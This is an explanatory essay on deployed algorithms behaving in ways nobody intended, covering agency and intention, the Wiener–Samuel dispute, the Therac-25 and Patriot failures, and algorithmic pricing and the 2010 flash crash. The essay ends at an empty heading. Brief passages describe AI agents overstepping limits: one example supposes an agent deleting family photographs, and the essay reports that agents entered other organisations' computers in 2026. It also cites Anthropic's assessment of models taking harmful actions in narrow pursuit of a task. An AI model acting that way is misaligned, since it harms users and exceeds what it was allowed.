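# When deployed algorithms do what nobody intended: the documented cases, and whether they involve agency

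## What counts as unintended behaviour, and what agency, intention and sentience mean

An algorithm is a set of instructions for turning an input into an output. Long division is one, though the word now usually means instructions that a computer follows. An organisation deploys an algorithm when it stops testing the algorithm and starts using it on real people, money or machines. A supermarket, for example, deploys a self-checkout till when it opens the till to shoppers. Deployed algorithms sometimes do things that nobody wanted. They have killed hospital patients, lost fortunes on stock exchanges, billed people for debts they did not owe and, in 2026, entered computers belonging to other organisations.

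Unintended behaviour is anything a system in use does that the people who built or deployed it did not want, whether or not it followed its instructions. The definition includes systems that followed their instructions because software can carry out its code perfectly and still ruin someone. People have long disputed whether this kind of harm ever requires a machine with something like a will or a mind, and they confuse the dispute by treating agency, intention and sentience as one thing.

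### Programs, objectives and proxies

A fixed program is software whose rules people wrote in full and which does not change through experience, such as a payroll program that multiplies hours by wages. In a learned system, training on data or feedback has set the behaviour. Developers of a modern spam filter, for example, collect messages that users have marked as junk, and an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers inside the filter until its classifications mostly match the users', so nobody writes out the filter's rules. If the payroll program makes an error, an investigator can look for the faulty line, but a spam filter that discards a job offer may have no faulty line because its behaviour depends on a great many numbers.

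An objective is what people build or train a system to achieve, such as the shortest travel time for a car's navigation system. A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for what people care about. A video site cannot measure enjoyment, so it counts minutes watched. An AI agent is a system that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal with little human input. A traveller might ask one for a cheap weekend in Lisbon and leave it to compare the flights, pick a hotel and pay. Today's agents are usually built on a language model, which is a learned system that produces text.

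### Five sources of unintended behaviour

Much of the engineering vocabulary for computer failure comes from *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004). In this taxonomy, a system fails either because it does not comply with its specification (the description of what it should do) or because the specification did not adequately describe what the system was for.

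A coding fault is the simplest way for a program not to comply. For example, a library wants to fine borrowers after fourteen days, but a programmer types four. Avižienis and colleagues distinguish the fault from the error, which is a wrong state inside the system, and from the failure, which is the wrong service that the user receives. A fault can lie dormant until a particular input activates it, and many errors never cause a failure. Years of trouble-free running are therefore weaker evidence of safety than they seem.

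A rule can also be wrong from the start. Suppose the library's program fines everyone whose book is not back by the due date, and that date falls on a day when the library is shut. The mistake is in the specification, so checking the code against it would find no error, because the program does what the specification requires.

A system can also pursue a proxy that departs from the real aim. Minutes watched, for example, may track enjoyment until a system gets very good at raising minutes watched. A related problem is an objective that leaves somebody out. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes the scheduling program that Starbucks used to fit shifts to predicted store traffic. The program worked as intended, but it gave priority to cost savings and did not account for workers' need for a steady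 income. Their schedules changed constantly, often at short notice, and their weekly hours swung dramatically. Hoffmann thinks it unlikely that Starbucks wanted the hardship, which would make it unintended. But the company did want the savings, so a barista might see the hardship as less of an accident.

Systems that each work properly can still cause harm when they interact. When a motorway jams, for example, several navigation apps may send their drivers down the same village road and jam that too. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which describes the AI company Google DeepMind's approach, classes such harms as structural, meaning that changing one person's behaviour or one system would not have been enough to prevent them.

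The remaining source is an agent's choice of means. The user sets a goal without specifying how to reach it, and the agent uses a method the user would have forbidden if they had thought of it. An agent told to free up space on a laptop might delete the family photographs because they are large files. Shah and colleagues divide such cases by what the system knew. If an agent running a power grid overloads a line without knowing that it needs maintenance, they call it a mistake. If a system knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent, they call it misalignment. They acknowledge that their "knowingly" is very broad and covers even an "instinctive" bias left by training. That breadth suits their purpose of choosing safeguards, but it makes the word a poor guide to whether the system has anything like a guilty mind.

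Real cases often have more than one of these sources. An agent may choose a bad method because its training rewarded a bad proxy, and a coding fault may do no damage until a second system acts on the output.

Hoffmann classes deliberate misuse as intentional harm, together with attacks on AI systems and systems designed to do harm. In a 2023 case Hoffmann recounts, users of the forum 4chan made hateful and violent imitations of celebrities with a voice-synthesis model from the company ElevenLabs. The developer did not want this, but the users did, and the model produced what they asked for. Many incidents fall between the plainly intended and the unforeseeable, because a developer neglected to think about the consequences or disregarded harm that was easy to foresee. Outsiders can rarely tell how developers made those decisions, so Hoffmann counts a doubtful case as unintentional unless there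 is evidence to the contrary. This convention will sometimes make a careless company look better than it should.

### Agency, intention and sentience

Intention means acting in order to bring about a particular outcome, not merely causing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* entry repeats a stock philosophical example in which someone turns on a light and so alerts a burglar. Turning on the light and alerting the burglar are the same event, and the person did both, but only turning on the light was intentional. An agent can therefore do harm through an action it chose without intending the harm.

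The usual view in philosophy is that only a being capable of intentional action is an agent. Some philosophers find this too demanding. Barandiaran and colleagues, whose account the encyclopedia summarises, hold that even a bacterium is a minimal agent, because it is distinct from its surroundings and acts by itself in line with a goal, its own continued existence. It doesn't need a mental representation of that goal. But they also require an agent to have a metabolism, which excludes every existing robot. That requirement is unhelpful for understanding harm by machines, since whether a program can select actions for their effects has little to do with whether it has a metabolism. It is more useful to understand agency as the capacity to select actions for their effects, and to treat it as a matter of degree.

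Whether a machine could also have intentions depends on what an intention is. The philosopher Daniel Dennett holds that attributing mental states to a system is appropriate when doing so successfully predicts its behaviour, and on that view nothing obvious rules out attributing them to an artificial system. Realists reply that the system must also have the right internal states, with the right content, and that it is far from obvious that any machine has them. Some researchers have tried to turn such ideas into formal tests.

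Sentience is the capacity to have experiences, and it does not require intelligence. Browning and Birch (2022), in *Animal sentience*, note that the word sometimes covers any subjective experience and sometimes only experiences that feel good or bad, such as pleasure or pain. The philosopher Jonathan Birch told the 80,000 Hours podcast that a being that can feel pain or pleasure is a proper object of moral concern even if it has no language or rationality.

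Everyday examples show that agency, intention and sentience don't always occur together. A chess program selects each move for its effect on the game, which is a narrow kind of agency, and we can say this without assuming that it suffers when it loses. A newborn baby feels hunger long before it can plan anything. A company can set out to ruin a competitor and spend years trying, although the company itself can't enjoy the result. Philosophers disagree about whether the intention belongs to the company or only to the people in it.

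### Agency by degrees

*Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) proposes four characteristics that increase a system's agency, particularly in combination, rather than sorting software into agents and non-agents.

- Underspecification: how far the system can accomplish a goal that people give it without their spelling out how.
- Directness of impact: how far its actions affect the world with no human stepping in between.
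- Goal-directedness: how far it acts as if someone had designed or trained it to achieve a particular quantifiable objective.
- Long-term planning: how far its design or training leads it to make decisions that depend on one another over time in order to reach a goal, or to make predictions over a long period.

The words "as if" in the definition of goal-directedness keep it clear of any claim about an inner life.

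Chan and colleagues illustrate the idea with a literature review. A researcher using a search engine types the queries, follows the links, reads the papers and writes the document. A more agentic system needs only the topic and goes through the literature on its own, so the user neither has to say which papers are relevant nor gets the chance to. This greatly increases underspecification but hardly changes directness of impact, because somebody still reads the document before anything happens. Directness would also rise if the system could email the review to a journal.

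Autonomy is a less useful measure, partly because people use the word in two senses. The first is the ability to run for a long time without a human operator, as many factory robots can. Chan and colleagues say that such robots are autonomous but have no agency, because their actions affect only the product they are making. This fits a little awkwardly with their own refusal to draw a yes-or-no line, and "very little agency" would be more consistent. The second sense comes from a standard AI textbook by Russell and Norvig, and *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) adopts it in its survey of 21 scholarly works. In this sense, a system lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's knowledge rather than its own observation and learning, so a fixed program has almost none, however long it runs unattended.

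Later work still treats agency as a matter of degree but changes the list of characteristics. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), for instance, grades agents by the complexity of the goals they can handle and by generality, the range of roles and tasks in which they work effectively. Chan and colleagues' four characteristics don't include generality, so a narrow trading program could score high on all of them while being useless for anything else.

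Some critics raise a serious objection to this language, calling AI agency a myth that hides the people who built the system and their responsibility for what it does. Chan and colleagues agree that people remain responsible, and they distinguish agency from consciousness and from ordinary bugs. But they defend using the word, because they argue that if software cannot have agency by definition, people will not notice when they are handing their own agency over to it. They draw a comparison with employment, where a court can hold an employer liable for negligent hiring even though the employee did the harm. The comparison is partly fair, but a court can also blame the employee, which it cannot do with software. This is one reason some writers fear a responsibility gap, in which a machine causes harm and no person seems to meet the usual conditions for blame.

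### Four mental states in criminal law

The Model Penal Code, a template for criminal statutes that the American Law Institute issued in 1962, distinguishes four culpable states of mind. Most US states use this classification, according to The ALI Adviser, the institute's blog. A person acts purposely when they consciously aim to cause the result, and knowingly when they are aware that the result is practically certain. They act recklessly when they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk, in a way that departs grossly from how a law-abiding person would behave. They act negligently when they fail to notice such a risk but should have been aware of it, and the failure departs grossly from the care a reasonable person would take.

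The teaching site LawShelf illustrates the difference between purpose and knowledge with a bomb on an aeroplane. The bomber wants to kill two of the passengers, and all one hundred people on board die. The bomber killed the two purposely and the other ninety-eight knowingly, because their deaths were not the aim but were sure to follow. The two lower mental states, recklessness and negligence, can be illustrated with drivers near a school. A driver who sees the children, understands the danger and speeds up anyway to save a minute is reckless. A driver who is fiddling with the radio and never notices the school may be negligent.

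Purpose, knowledge and recklessness depend on what was in the person's mind. Negligence depends on what the person should have been aware of, so a court does not need to consider a program's own states to find that a manager was negligent in releasing it. Where a statute does not say which mental state an offence requires, the Code requires at least recklessness, so negligence is not enough.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses "recklessness" in another sense. In a 2026 assessment of its models' conduct, it defined the word as "a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task". This definition does not require awareness of the risk, so showing that a model meets it does not show that the model would be reckless under the Code.

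### How well a case is documented

The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* separates AI incidents, in which harm has happened, from AI hazards, in which it could still happen. The cause may be uncertain even when the harm is not, and the records vary greatly in quality.

The best-documented cases have an official inquiry, a court finding or a published technical investigation behind them. Inquiries can often compel witnesses to testify and organisations to hand over internal papers. A published investigation lets other engineers follow the reasoning from the logs or the code to the cause. A lawsuit can force an organisation to inspect its software, although a settlement out of court may leave no finding. In Arkansas, a program cut the home-care hours of disabled people whose needs, in many cases, had not changed. According to Hoffmann, people kept complaining, but neither the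 state agency nor the vendor found anything wrong until a lawsuit made them inspect the software. It had mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy, and made incorrect calculations for more than 19% of the people in the programme.

Because a company holds the logs and decides what to publish, its self-reports are weaker evidence, though they may be the only source. In its assessment, Anthropic withdrew part of an account it had published in July 2026, saying it had relied on a model's own statements to make too strong a claim about what the model believed. It also gave METR, an outside evaluation organisation, access to transcripts and staff for an independent investigation. Anthropic deserves credit for correcting the record publicly, but the error matters here because any finding about intention would have to rest on the model's beliefs.

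Databases that rely on press reports have a different weakness, which is that they contain only what journalists choose to cover. The AI Incident Database, a nonprofit collection, held more than 1,200 incidents by October 2025. Hoffmann, whose own cases come from it, warns that it overrepresents incidents that grab attention or fit a current debate. A scheduling program that disrupts people's weeks is less likely to be reported than a faked celebrity voice, so the database is more useful for finding cases than for estimating how common they are.

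## The Wiener and Samuel dispute and early deadly software faults, 1960 to 1991

In 1960, well before computers controlled hospital equipment, two Americans disagreed in the journal *Science* about whether a machine needs a will of its own to be dangerous. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. Arthur Samuel, who worked for the computer company IBM, had written a checkers (draughts) program that Wiener used as an example.

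### Wiener on speed and literal goals

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) rejected the popular assumption that nothing can come out of a machine unless people have put it in, and that people can therefore always step in and change what it does. He thought this gave false comfort because, even if people can eventually understand any machine's behaviour, they may do so only long after it has finished the job. Similarly, a car may hit the wall before the driver can react to what they see and brake.

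Wiener reported that checkers programs that learned from past games could clearly outplay the person who had programmed them after 10 to 20 hours. A simple game-playing program scores every legal move by adding up such things as pieces won or lost and the mobility of the remaining pieces, each multiplied by a weight that the programmer has chosen. It then plays the move with the highest score. A learning program also reviews the record of past games and works out which weights went best with winning. The learning programs were still clumsy in the endgame and could consider only a fixed list of factors, but Wiener thought they had escaped the "completely effective control" of their makers. A few years later, in *God and Golem, Inc*, he was a little more guarded and wrote that Samuel's program "learns, or at least appears to learn".

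Wiener also worried about the goals machines are given. If the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum productivity, it may make so many unsaleable bottles that the owner goes bankrupt before finding out that production should have stopped six months earlier. Proxies like the number of bottles would later cause failures on a far larger scale in learned systems. Wiener imagined a worse outcome for a machine that learned to direct a push-button war. It would have to learn from a war game, because enough real wars to train it would probably have wiped out humanity. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country really wanted, the machine might sacrifice the country to win on points.

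He compared such machines with the magic in old stories. In "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", a boy makes a broom carry water and nearly drowns because he can't stop it. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and receives it as a consolation payment after machinery kills his son. The magic in these stories does literally what people ask for, and Wiener expected the same trouble wherever people start a fast, irrevocable process without making sure its purpose is the one they want.

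Wiener added that an off switch is no use to someone who doesn't know it's time to press it. He compared this with locomotor ataxia, a condition in which patients' muscles may work perfectly but they cannot stand, because they can no longer sense their body's position.

In one passage, Wiener does suggest something closer to a rebellious machine. Slave owners want slaves to be both intelligent and obedient, but he thought complete intelligence and complete obedience were incompatible. He suspected that clever Greek slaves had often dominated their Roman masters, and he feared something similar as machines improved. A slave who manipulates a master has wishes of their own, so this comparison, unlike the bottle factory example, seems to require that the machine have a will.

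### Samuel on whose intentions they are

Samuel replied in *Science* four months later. He denied that a machine is a genie or has a will, according to the extracts in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. He wrote that nothing comes out of a machine that has not gone in, except in "an infrequent case of malfunctioning". He argued that the intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions" derived from those by rules the programmer specified. In his view, anyone who believes otherwise believes either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

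That choice leaves out a common position in philosophy, that the human will is real and also the product of a physical brain. If this is right, being mechanical does not by itself rule out having a will. But we can judge a checkers program from 1960 without settling this question, and it is hard to see what a will would add to an explanation of its moves.

The phrase "subsidiary intentions" has to cover a lot, though. Samuel chose the rule by which his program adjusted its weights, but he could not have listed the resulting weights beforehand. The two men's main claims are therefore compatible. Samuel was describing where a machine's goals come from, and Wiener was asking whether people can foresee what will follow from those goals and intervene in time. A machine with no will of its own can still cause harm that people fail to foresee or stop.

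Samuel never came to share Wiener's concern. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called the technology "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Samuel (1981), in draft comments on an earlier paper of Wiener's, described the later Wiener as having an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation and judged those fears largely unjustified. But the same drafts quote Wiener's 1952 statement that the machine's dangers came not from an independent will but from "our own stupidities and shortcomings", and Samuel wrote that this conclusion was still valid. He therefore agreed with at least the younger Wiener about the source of the danger. He disagreed about its size, and he thought people who followed Wiener's 1960 article were blaming computers for human failings.

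Wiener had to argue from games, fables and imaginary factories. Over the next three decades, real deaths provided better evidence. The programs that caused them were fixed and could not learn.

### The Therac-25 overdoses

The Therac-25 was a radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a company owned by the Canadian government. Hospitals and clinics in the United States and Canada had eleven. Between June 1985 and January 1987, six patients received massive overdoses, and three of them died from the overdose or related complications. No official body held a full inquiry, so *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the events from lawsuits, correspondence and the files of the American and Canadian regulators.

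The machine treated shallow tumours with a beam of electrons and deeper ones with X-rays, which it made by firing the electrons at a target. X-ray treatment needed a beam current about 100 times greater, because the cone-shaped filter that evened out the X-rays also absorbed much of their strength. A rotating turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path: magnets to spread the beam in electron mode, or the target and filter in X-ray mode. A third position held a mirror and a light for lining up the patient, and the beam was never supposed to come on there. The great danger was that a powerful beam could come on with the turntable in the wrong position.

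An older model, the Therac-20, guarded against this with separate circuits that monitored the beam and with mechanical interlocks, which physically prevent a machine from running in an unsafe state. AECL decided not to duplicate all of this hardware on the Therac-25 and relied on software checks instead. One programmer had written the software over several years, partly by adapting routines from earlier models. AECL's 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors, yet it put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in 100 billion, without justifying the number.

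#### The editing fault

On 21 March 1986, an experienced operator at the East Texas Cancer Center in Tyler was preparing to treat a man's back with electrons. She typed "x" for X-ray by mistake, moved the cursor up, changed it to "e", and pressed the return key several times to accept the other values. The screen showed that the beam was ready, so she turned it on. The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54". The display showed a dose of 6 units of radiation instead of the 202 she had requested.

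According to Leveson and Turner, this would not have alarmed the operator much, because the machine often stopped for minor reasons and the manual did not explain the error code. She pressed the key that resumed treatment. The patient had felt as if someone had poured hot coffee on his back, and he was getting up to find help when the beam came on again. The operator couldn't see or hear him because the video monitor was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken. Later simulations suggested a dose of 16,500 to 25,000 rads (a unit of absorbed radiation) in less than a second, instead of the 180 his doctors had prescribed. He died five months later.

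Three weeks after this accident, the same operator made the same correction while treating a man with skin cancer on his face, and the patient died on 1 May. Fritz Hager, the hospital's physicist, took the machine out of service and worked with the operator until they could produce Malfunction 54 at will by editing quickly. An AECL engineer could not reproduce the error until Hager explained how fast he had to type.

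The software ran several tasks at once, and these tasks shared information in memory. The fault worked as follows:

1. The operator entered the type of beam and its energy, and one task stored a code for them in two bytes of memory.
2. A second task read one of the bytes, looked up the matching beam settings and began to set the magnets that bent the beam. This took about eight seconds.
3. During those eight seconds a delay routine ran several times, and it was supposed to notice any changes the operator made. But it looked for changes only while a particular marker was on, and it switched that marker off at the end of its first run. It missed any later change.
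4. If the operator changed "x" to "e" and returned to the bottom of the screen within the eight seconds, the screen showed electron treatment. A third task read the other byte and moved the turntable to the electron position. The beam settings were still the ones for X-rays.
5. The software apparently had no check that compared the turntable's position with the beam settings, so it allowed the treatment to go ahead.

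Programmers call this a race condition, because the result depends on the order in which simultaneous activities finish. A slow typist might use the machine for years without triggering it. The false reading of 6 units had a separate cause. The beam was so intense that it overwhelmed the chambers that measured the dose, and they gave a low figure. AECL itself supplied the description of the software fault to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and Leveson and Turner say this description leaves some questions open.

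The same fault was in the Therac-20. At the University of Chicago, the physicist Frank Borger noticed that his machine blew fuses whenever a new class of students began to use it. The students made and corrected mistakes in unusual ways, and Borger eventually traced the blown fuses to certain sequences of edits. The hardware had prevented the beam from coming on. Accidents rarely allow a comparison this close to a controlled experiment, and this one is strong evidence that the decision to leave the hardware protection out of the Therac-25 mattered more than the faulty code.

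#### The counter that returned to zero

A different fault injured a patient in Yakima, Washington, on 17 January 1987. The operator had moved the turntable to the mirror position to check the patient's alignment, then gave the "set" command that should have moved it back for treatment.

While the machine was waiting for everything to be in place, a routine called Set-Up Test ran several hundred times, adding one to a stored number called Class3 on each pass. Another routine checked the position of the turntable only if Class3 was not zero. But Class3 occupied only one byte of memory, which can hold numbers from 0 to 255, so it went back to zero on every 256th pass.

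The operator gave the command at the moment Class3 was zero, so the software skipped the check and turned on the full beam with the mirror still in its path and neither the X-ray target nor the spreading magnets in use. The patient should have received 86 rads in total and may have received 8,000 to 10,000. He already had terminal cancer and died in April. AECL fixed the fault by changing the routine to set Class3 to a fixed nonzero value instead of adding one each time.

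#### Why AECL did not believe the reports

The first patient, in Marietta, Georgia, told the technician right after her treatment in June 1985 that the machine had burned her. The technician said that was impossible. The hospital's physicist asked AECL whether the machine could deliver electrons without spreading the beam, and three days later its engineers said it could not. The woman lost a breast and the use of her arm.

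In July a patient in Hamilton, Ontario, suffered an overdose after the operator restarted the treatment several times because the display kept showing that no dose had been given. AECL could not reproduce the problem but suspected a faulty switch on the turntable. It altered the design and told hospitals that the new version was at least 100,000 times safer, but admitted in its report to the FDA that it could not be sure what had caused the accident. An independent consultant and the Canadian radiation regulator wanted a separate device to verify the turntable's position, but AECL did not install one at the time.

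The claim about safety then helped to hide the next overdose. When a woman in Yakima developed a striped burn in December 1985, the hospital's staff X-rayed her heating pad to see whether its wires matched the pattern. AECL told them in writing that neither a malfunction nor an operator error could have caused the damage. The hospital's physicist later explained that the staff had not believed the accelerator could be at fault, given such an improvement in safety. After the first accident in Tyler, AECL staff again said that an overdose was impossible and, by the hospital physicist's account, that they knew of no other overdoses. They suggested an electric shock as the cause, but an independent engineering firm ruled that out.

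Some of AECL's statements are difficult to excuse, but Leveson, in *Medical Devices*, also points to an ordinary error of reasoning. The software had worked tens of thousands of times before it overdosed anyone, and AECL took its reliability as proof of its safety. Investigators also assumed that any fault must be in the hardware, so they inspected only the hardware. Nobody can now say which software fault caused the first three accidents, although the second Yakima fault is a plausible explanation for the one at Hamilton.

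Four days after the second accident in Tyler, AECL told hospitals to remove the cap from the cursor-up key and fix its switch contacts open, for example with electrical tape. The FDA objected that the letter did not describe the defect or the danger. In February 1987 the agency concluded that routine treatment should stop until AECL had made further changes, including a hardware interlock on the turntable. AECL also added a circuit that cut off the beam after a single excessive pulse, whatever the software was doing.

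Wiener's remarks about information fit the operator in Tyler well. The overdose was too fast for anyone to interrupt. She had time to stop between the two bursts, but her screen wrongly indicated that the patient had received too little radiation, and her monitors showed nothing. Wiener's bottle factory example fits less well, because the Therac-25 had the right purpose. The hospital wanted a prescribed dose in a prescribed place, and the software failed to deliver it.

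### The Patriot clock at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit an American barracks near Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, killing 28 soldiers and wounding 97 people. A Patriot missile battery protecting the nearby air base did not fire, as the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure* reported that May. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, interviewed the officials responsible and reviewed the program code. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) concluded that an inaccurate time calculation had made the system look for the Scud in the wrong part of the sky.

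When a Patriot's radar detects a possible missile, the computer uses the object's speed and the time of the last detection to predict where it will be next. It then examines only a limited area, called the range gate, around that point. If the object appears there, the system confirms it as a target.

The Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers, so the computer had to multiply the count by 0.1 to get seconds. In binary, 0.1 runs on for ever as 0.000110011001100..., much as one third does in decimals as 0.333.... The computer did its arithmetic in small stores called registers, which were 24 bits long, so it cut the number off. *Two disasters caused by computer arithmetic errors* calculates that the stored number was too small by about 0.000000095. Over 100 hours, or 3,600,000 tenths of a second, the error grows to 3,600,000 × 0.000000095, or about 0.34 seconds.

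GAO listed how the error grew while the system stayed on:

| Hours of continuous operation | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The distances imply a missile speed of about 2,000 metres a second. At the Scud speed GAO gives elsewhere, 3,750 miles an hour, the last distance would be about 575 metres. The difference hardly matters, because the target was outside the range gate after about 20 hours, and the battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100.

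In *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* (1992), Skeel noticed a puzzle in this explanation. To follow a missile, the computer needs the time between two radar pulses, not the time since it was switched on. If the clock times of both pulses are too small by the same proportion, the difference between them is wrong by only about one part in a million. Skeel made enquiries and found that programmers had recently added a more accurate way of converting the clock time, to help the system cope with fast missiles, but had put it in only some of the half a dozen or so places that needed it. Because of this partial change, the computer was subtracting a less accurate time from a more accurate one, so the accumulated error of a third of a second remained instead of almost cancelling out.

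The original designers had reasons not to worry about 100 hours of continuous operation. They had built the Patriot to shoot down Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles in Europe, which flew at less than half the speed of a Scud, and they expected it to move to a new site every few hours. In Saudi Arabia the batteries mostly stayed in place and kept running. The fault lay partly in the code and partly in the army using the system in a way its designers had not planned for.

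The army also had a warning on 11 February, when it received Israeli data showing a 20% shift in the range gate after eight hours. Patriot officials said that the system would lose a Scud once the shift reached 50%, which would take about 20 hours at that rate, but they did not calculate this. They assumed that other users were not running their systems for so long, and released corrected software on 16 February. Five days later they told users that "very long run times" could cause a problem, but did not say how long was too long. Restarting the computer would have set the clock back to zero in 60 to 90 seconds. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

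Here too the people in charge could easily have prevented the failure but lacked the information that would have led them to do so. Skeel adds that there were serious doubts about whether Patriots could hit Scuds at all. The clock error explains why the battery did not fire, but the soldiers might have died even if it had fired.

### Samuel's exception for malfunctioning

Samuel allowed that a malfunctioning machine might produce something nobody had put into it. If he meant broken parts, neither the Therac-25's software faults nor the Patriot's clock would qualify. A one-byte counter is supposed to return to zero after 255, and a 24-bit register is supposed to hold 24 bits. Both computers carried out instructions that people had written, so Samuel's rule holds in both cases, but it did not protect the patients or the soldiers.

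Floridi, Fresco and Primiero (2014), in *On malfunctioning software*, defend something close to this strict reading. A well-designed screwdriver can fail because its tip has worn away. Software does not wear out like that, and they argue that when a program cannot do what people want from it, the mistake always comes from its design. The faulty program may be correctly carrying out a design that nobody intended. *Can't software malfunction* disputes this, arguing that modern software is too complex for engineers to control completely, and that so many people help make and run it that its performance can vary without any hardware failure or design error. Many people had worked on the Patriot's software, and the army modified it six times during the conflict. But an investigator can still identify the places where the better time conversion was missing, just as one can identify the byte that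 was too small, so Floridi and colleagues' account seems better for these two systems.

Samuel could instead have meant any behaviour that the programmer did not intend. His exception would then include all the deaths at Tyler and Dhahran, and his argument would depend mostly on the word "infrequent", which would support it poorly. The Therac-25's faults were rare only because their triggers were rare, and Hager could produce an overdose at will once he knew how to type the entries that triggered it. The Patriot's error was not rare, since it grew by the same amount every hour the computer was on.

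None of this supports the idea that the machines had wills. A counter, a skipped check and a mirror fully explain the second Yakima accident, without any desire to harm the patient. Samuel was right about that, and later writers have defended the same view for far more capable systems. But the programmer did not intend the accident, so the programmer's intentions do not explain it either.

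## Trading and pricing programs, 2010 to 2026

The Therac-25 and Patriot failures each involved a single system. By 2010, many programs that traded shares or set prices were reacting to other programs, often faster than any person could follow. Even very simple rules could produce results that nobody would have expected from reading each program separately. The pricing of a book about flies is the easiest example to work through.

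### The $23 million book

In April 2011, a member of the biologist Michael Eisen's laboratory went on Amazon to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook from 1992. According to Neatorama's *The $24 Million Book on Amazon* (2011), Amazon listed 15 used copies from $35.54 and two new copies from $1,730,045.91.

Eisen kept watching the two new copies and worked out what the sellers, profnath and bordeebook, were doing. The Register (2011) quotes his explanation. Once a day, profnath set its price at 0.9983 times bordeebook's. A few hours later, bordeebook set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's new one. A full cycle therefore multiplied both prices by

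0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.2684

That is a rise of about 27% a day, which doubles a price roughly every three days. January Magazine's *The 23 Million Dollar Book* (2011) reports that Eisen watched the prices from 8 to 18 April, long enough for ten cycles. If profnath was asking $1,730,045.91 at the start, bordeebook's first mark-up would have set its price at about $2.2 million, and ten cycles would have raised that to about $23.7 million. The actual peak was $23,698,655.93, so the two rules explain nearly all of the price. At the same rate, a copy that started at $35.54 would reach that peak in about eight weeks.

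Each rule was reasonable on its own. Profnath wanted to be slightly cheaper than the competition. Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook* summarises Eisen's guess that bordeebook did not have the book and needed a margin because it would have to buy a copy elsewhere if someone ordered it. The prices climbed because the product of the two sellers' multipliers was greater than one. If bordeebook had added less than about 0.17%, both prices would have drifted down instead. A maximum price in either program would also have stopped the climb, but apparently neither had one. The climb ended when profnath noticed it, according to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011).

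### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

A year earlier, a similar kind of feedback had briefly erased hundreds of billions of dollars from the value of the American stock market. The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a joint report by the staffs of two regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reprinted an edited version of its summary.

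Investors were already nervous that day about Greek government debt. At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a mutual fund company, which the press soon identified as Waddell & Reed, began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. An E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The fund company was selling them to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. By then, the value of the orders waiting to buy E-minis had fallen by more than half since the morning.

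The fund left the selling to a program. Each minute, the program tried to sell contracts equal to 9% of the market's trading volume in the previous minute, regardless of price or how quickly the sale was going. In an earlier sale of this size, the fund had combined manual trading with programs that adjusted for price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell. This time the whole sale took 20 minutes.

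The program used trading volume as a proxy for how much selling the market could absorb. This usually works, because a busy market tends to have plenty of buyers. But the first buyers were mostly high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and avoid holding much for long. They built up about 3,300 contracts, then sold about 2,000 of them between 2:41 and 2:44. In those minutes they traded nearly 140,000 contracts, a third of all the trading. The higher volume made the fund's program sell faster. If the market trades 50,000 contracts in a minute, the program tries to sell 4,500. If traders pass the same contracts around twice as fast, it tries to sell 9,000, even though no new investors want to keep them.

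The price fell about 3% in four minutes. Then the high-frequency traders began trading rapidly with each other, which the regulators compared to a game of hot potato. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The price dropped another 1.7%. At 2:45:28, buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained, less than 1% of the morning's level.

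At that moment an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise. The fund's program kept selling during the recovery until about 2:51.

The disruption was worse in individual shares. Many of the firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell shares had programmed their systems to pause after a sudden move, so that staff could check whether the prices were real. Some of these firms then left the market. Exchange rules required them to keep an offer open at all times, so they had placeholder offers at absurd prices, and customers' automatic orders now reached these. Shares in Accenture, a consulting company, traded at $39.98 at 2:46, at one cent at 2:49 and at $39.51 by 2:50. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities because the prices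 were at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels.

Pausing therefore had opposite effects in the two markets. The exchange stopped everyone at once, so nobody could trade at an unreasonable price during the pause. The share-trading firms each had a sensible reason to stop, but because they stopped separately, customers who were still trading had almost no one to trade with.

### Disputes about the cause

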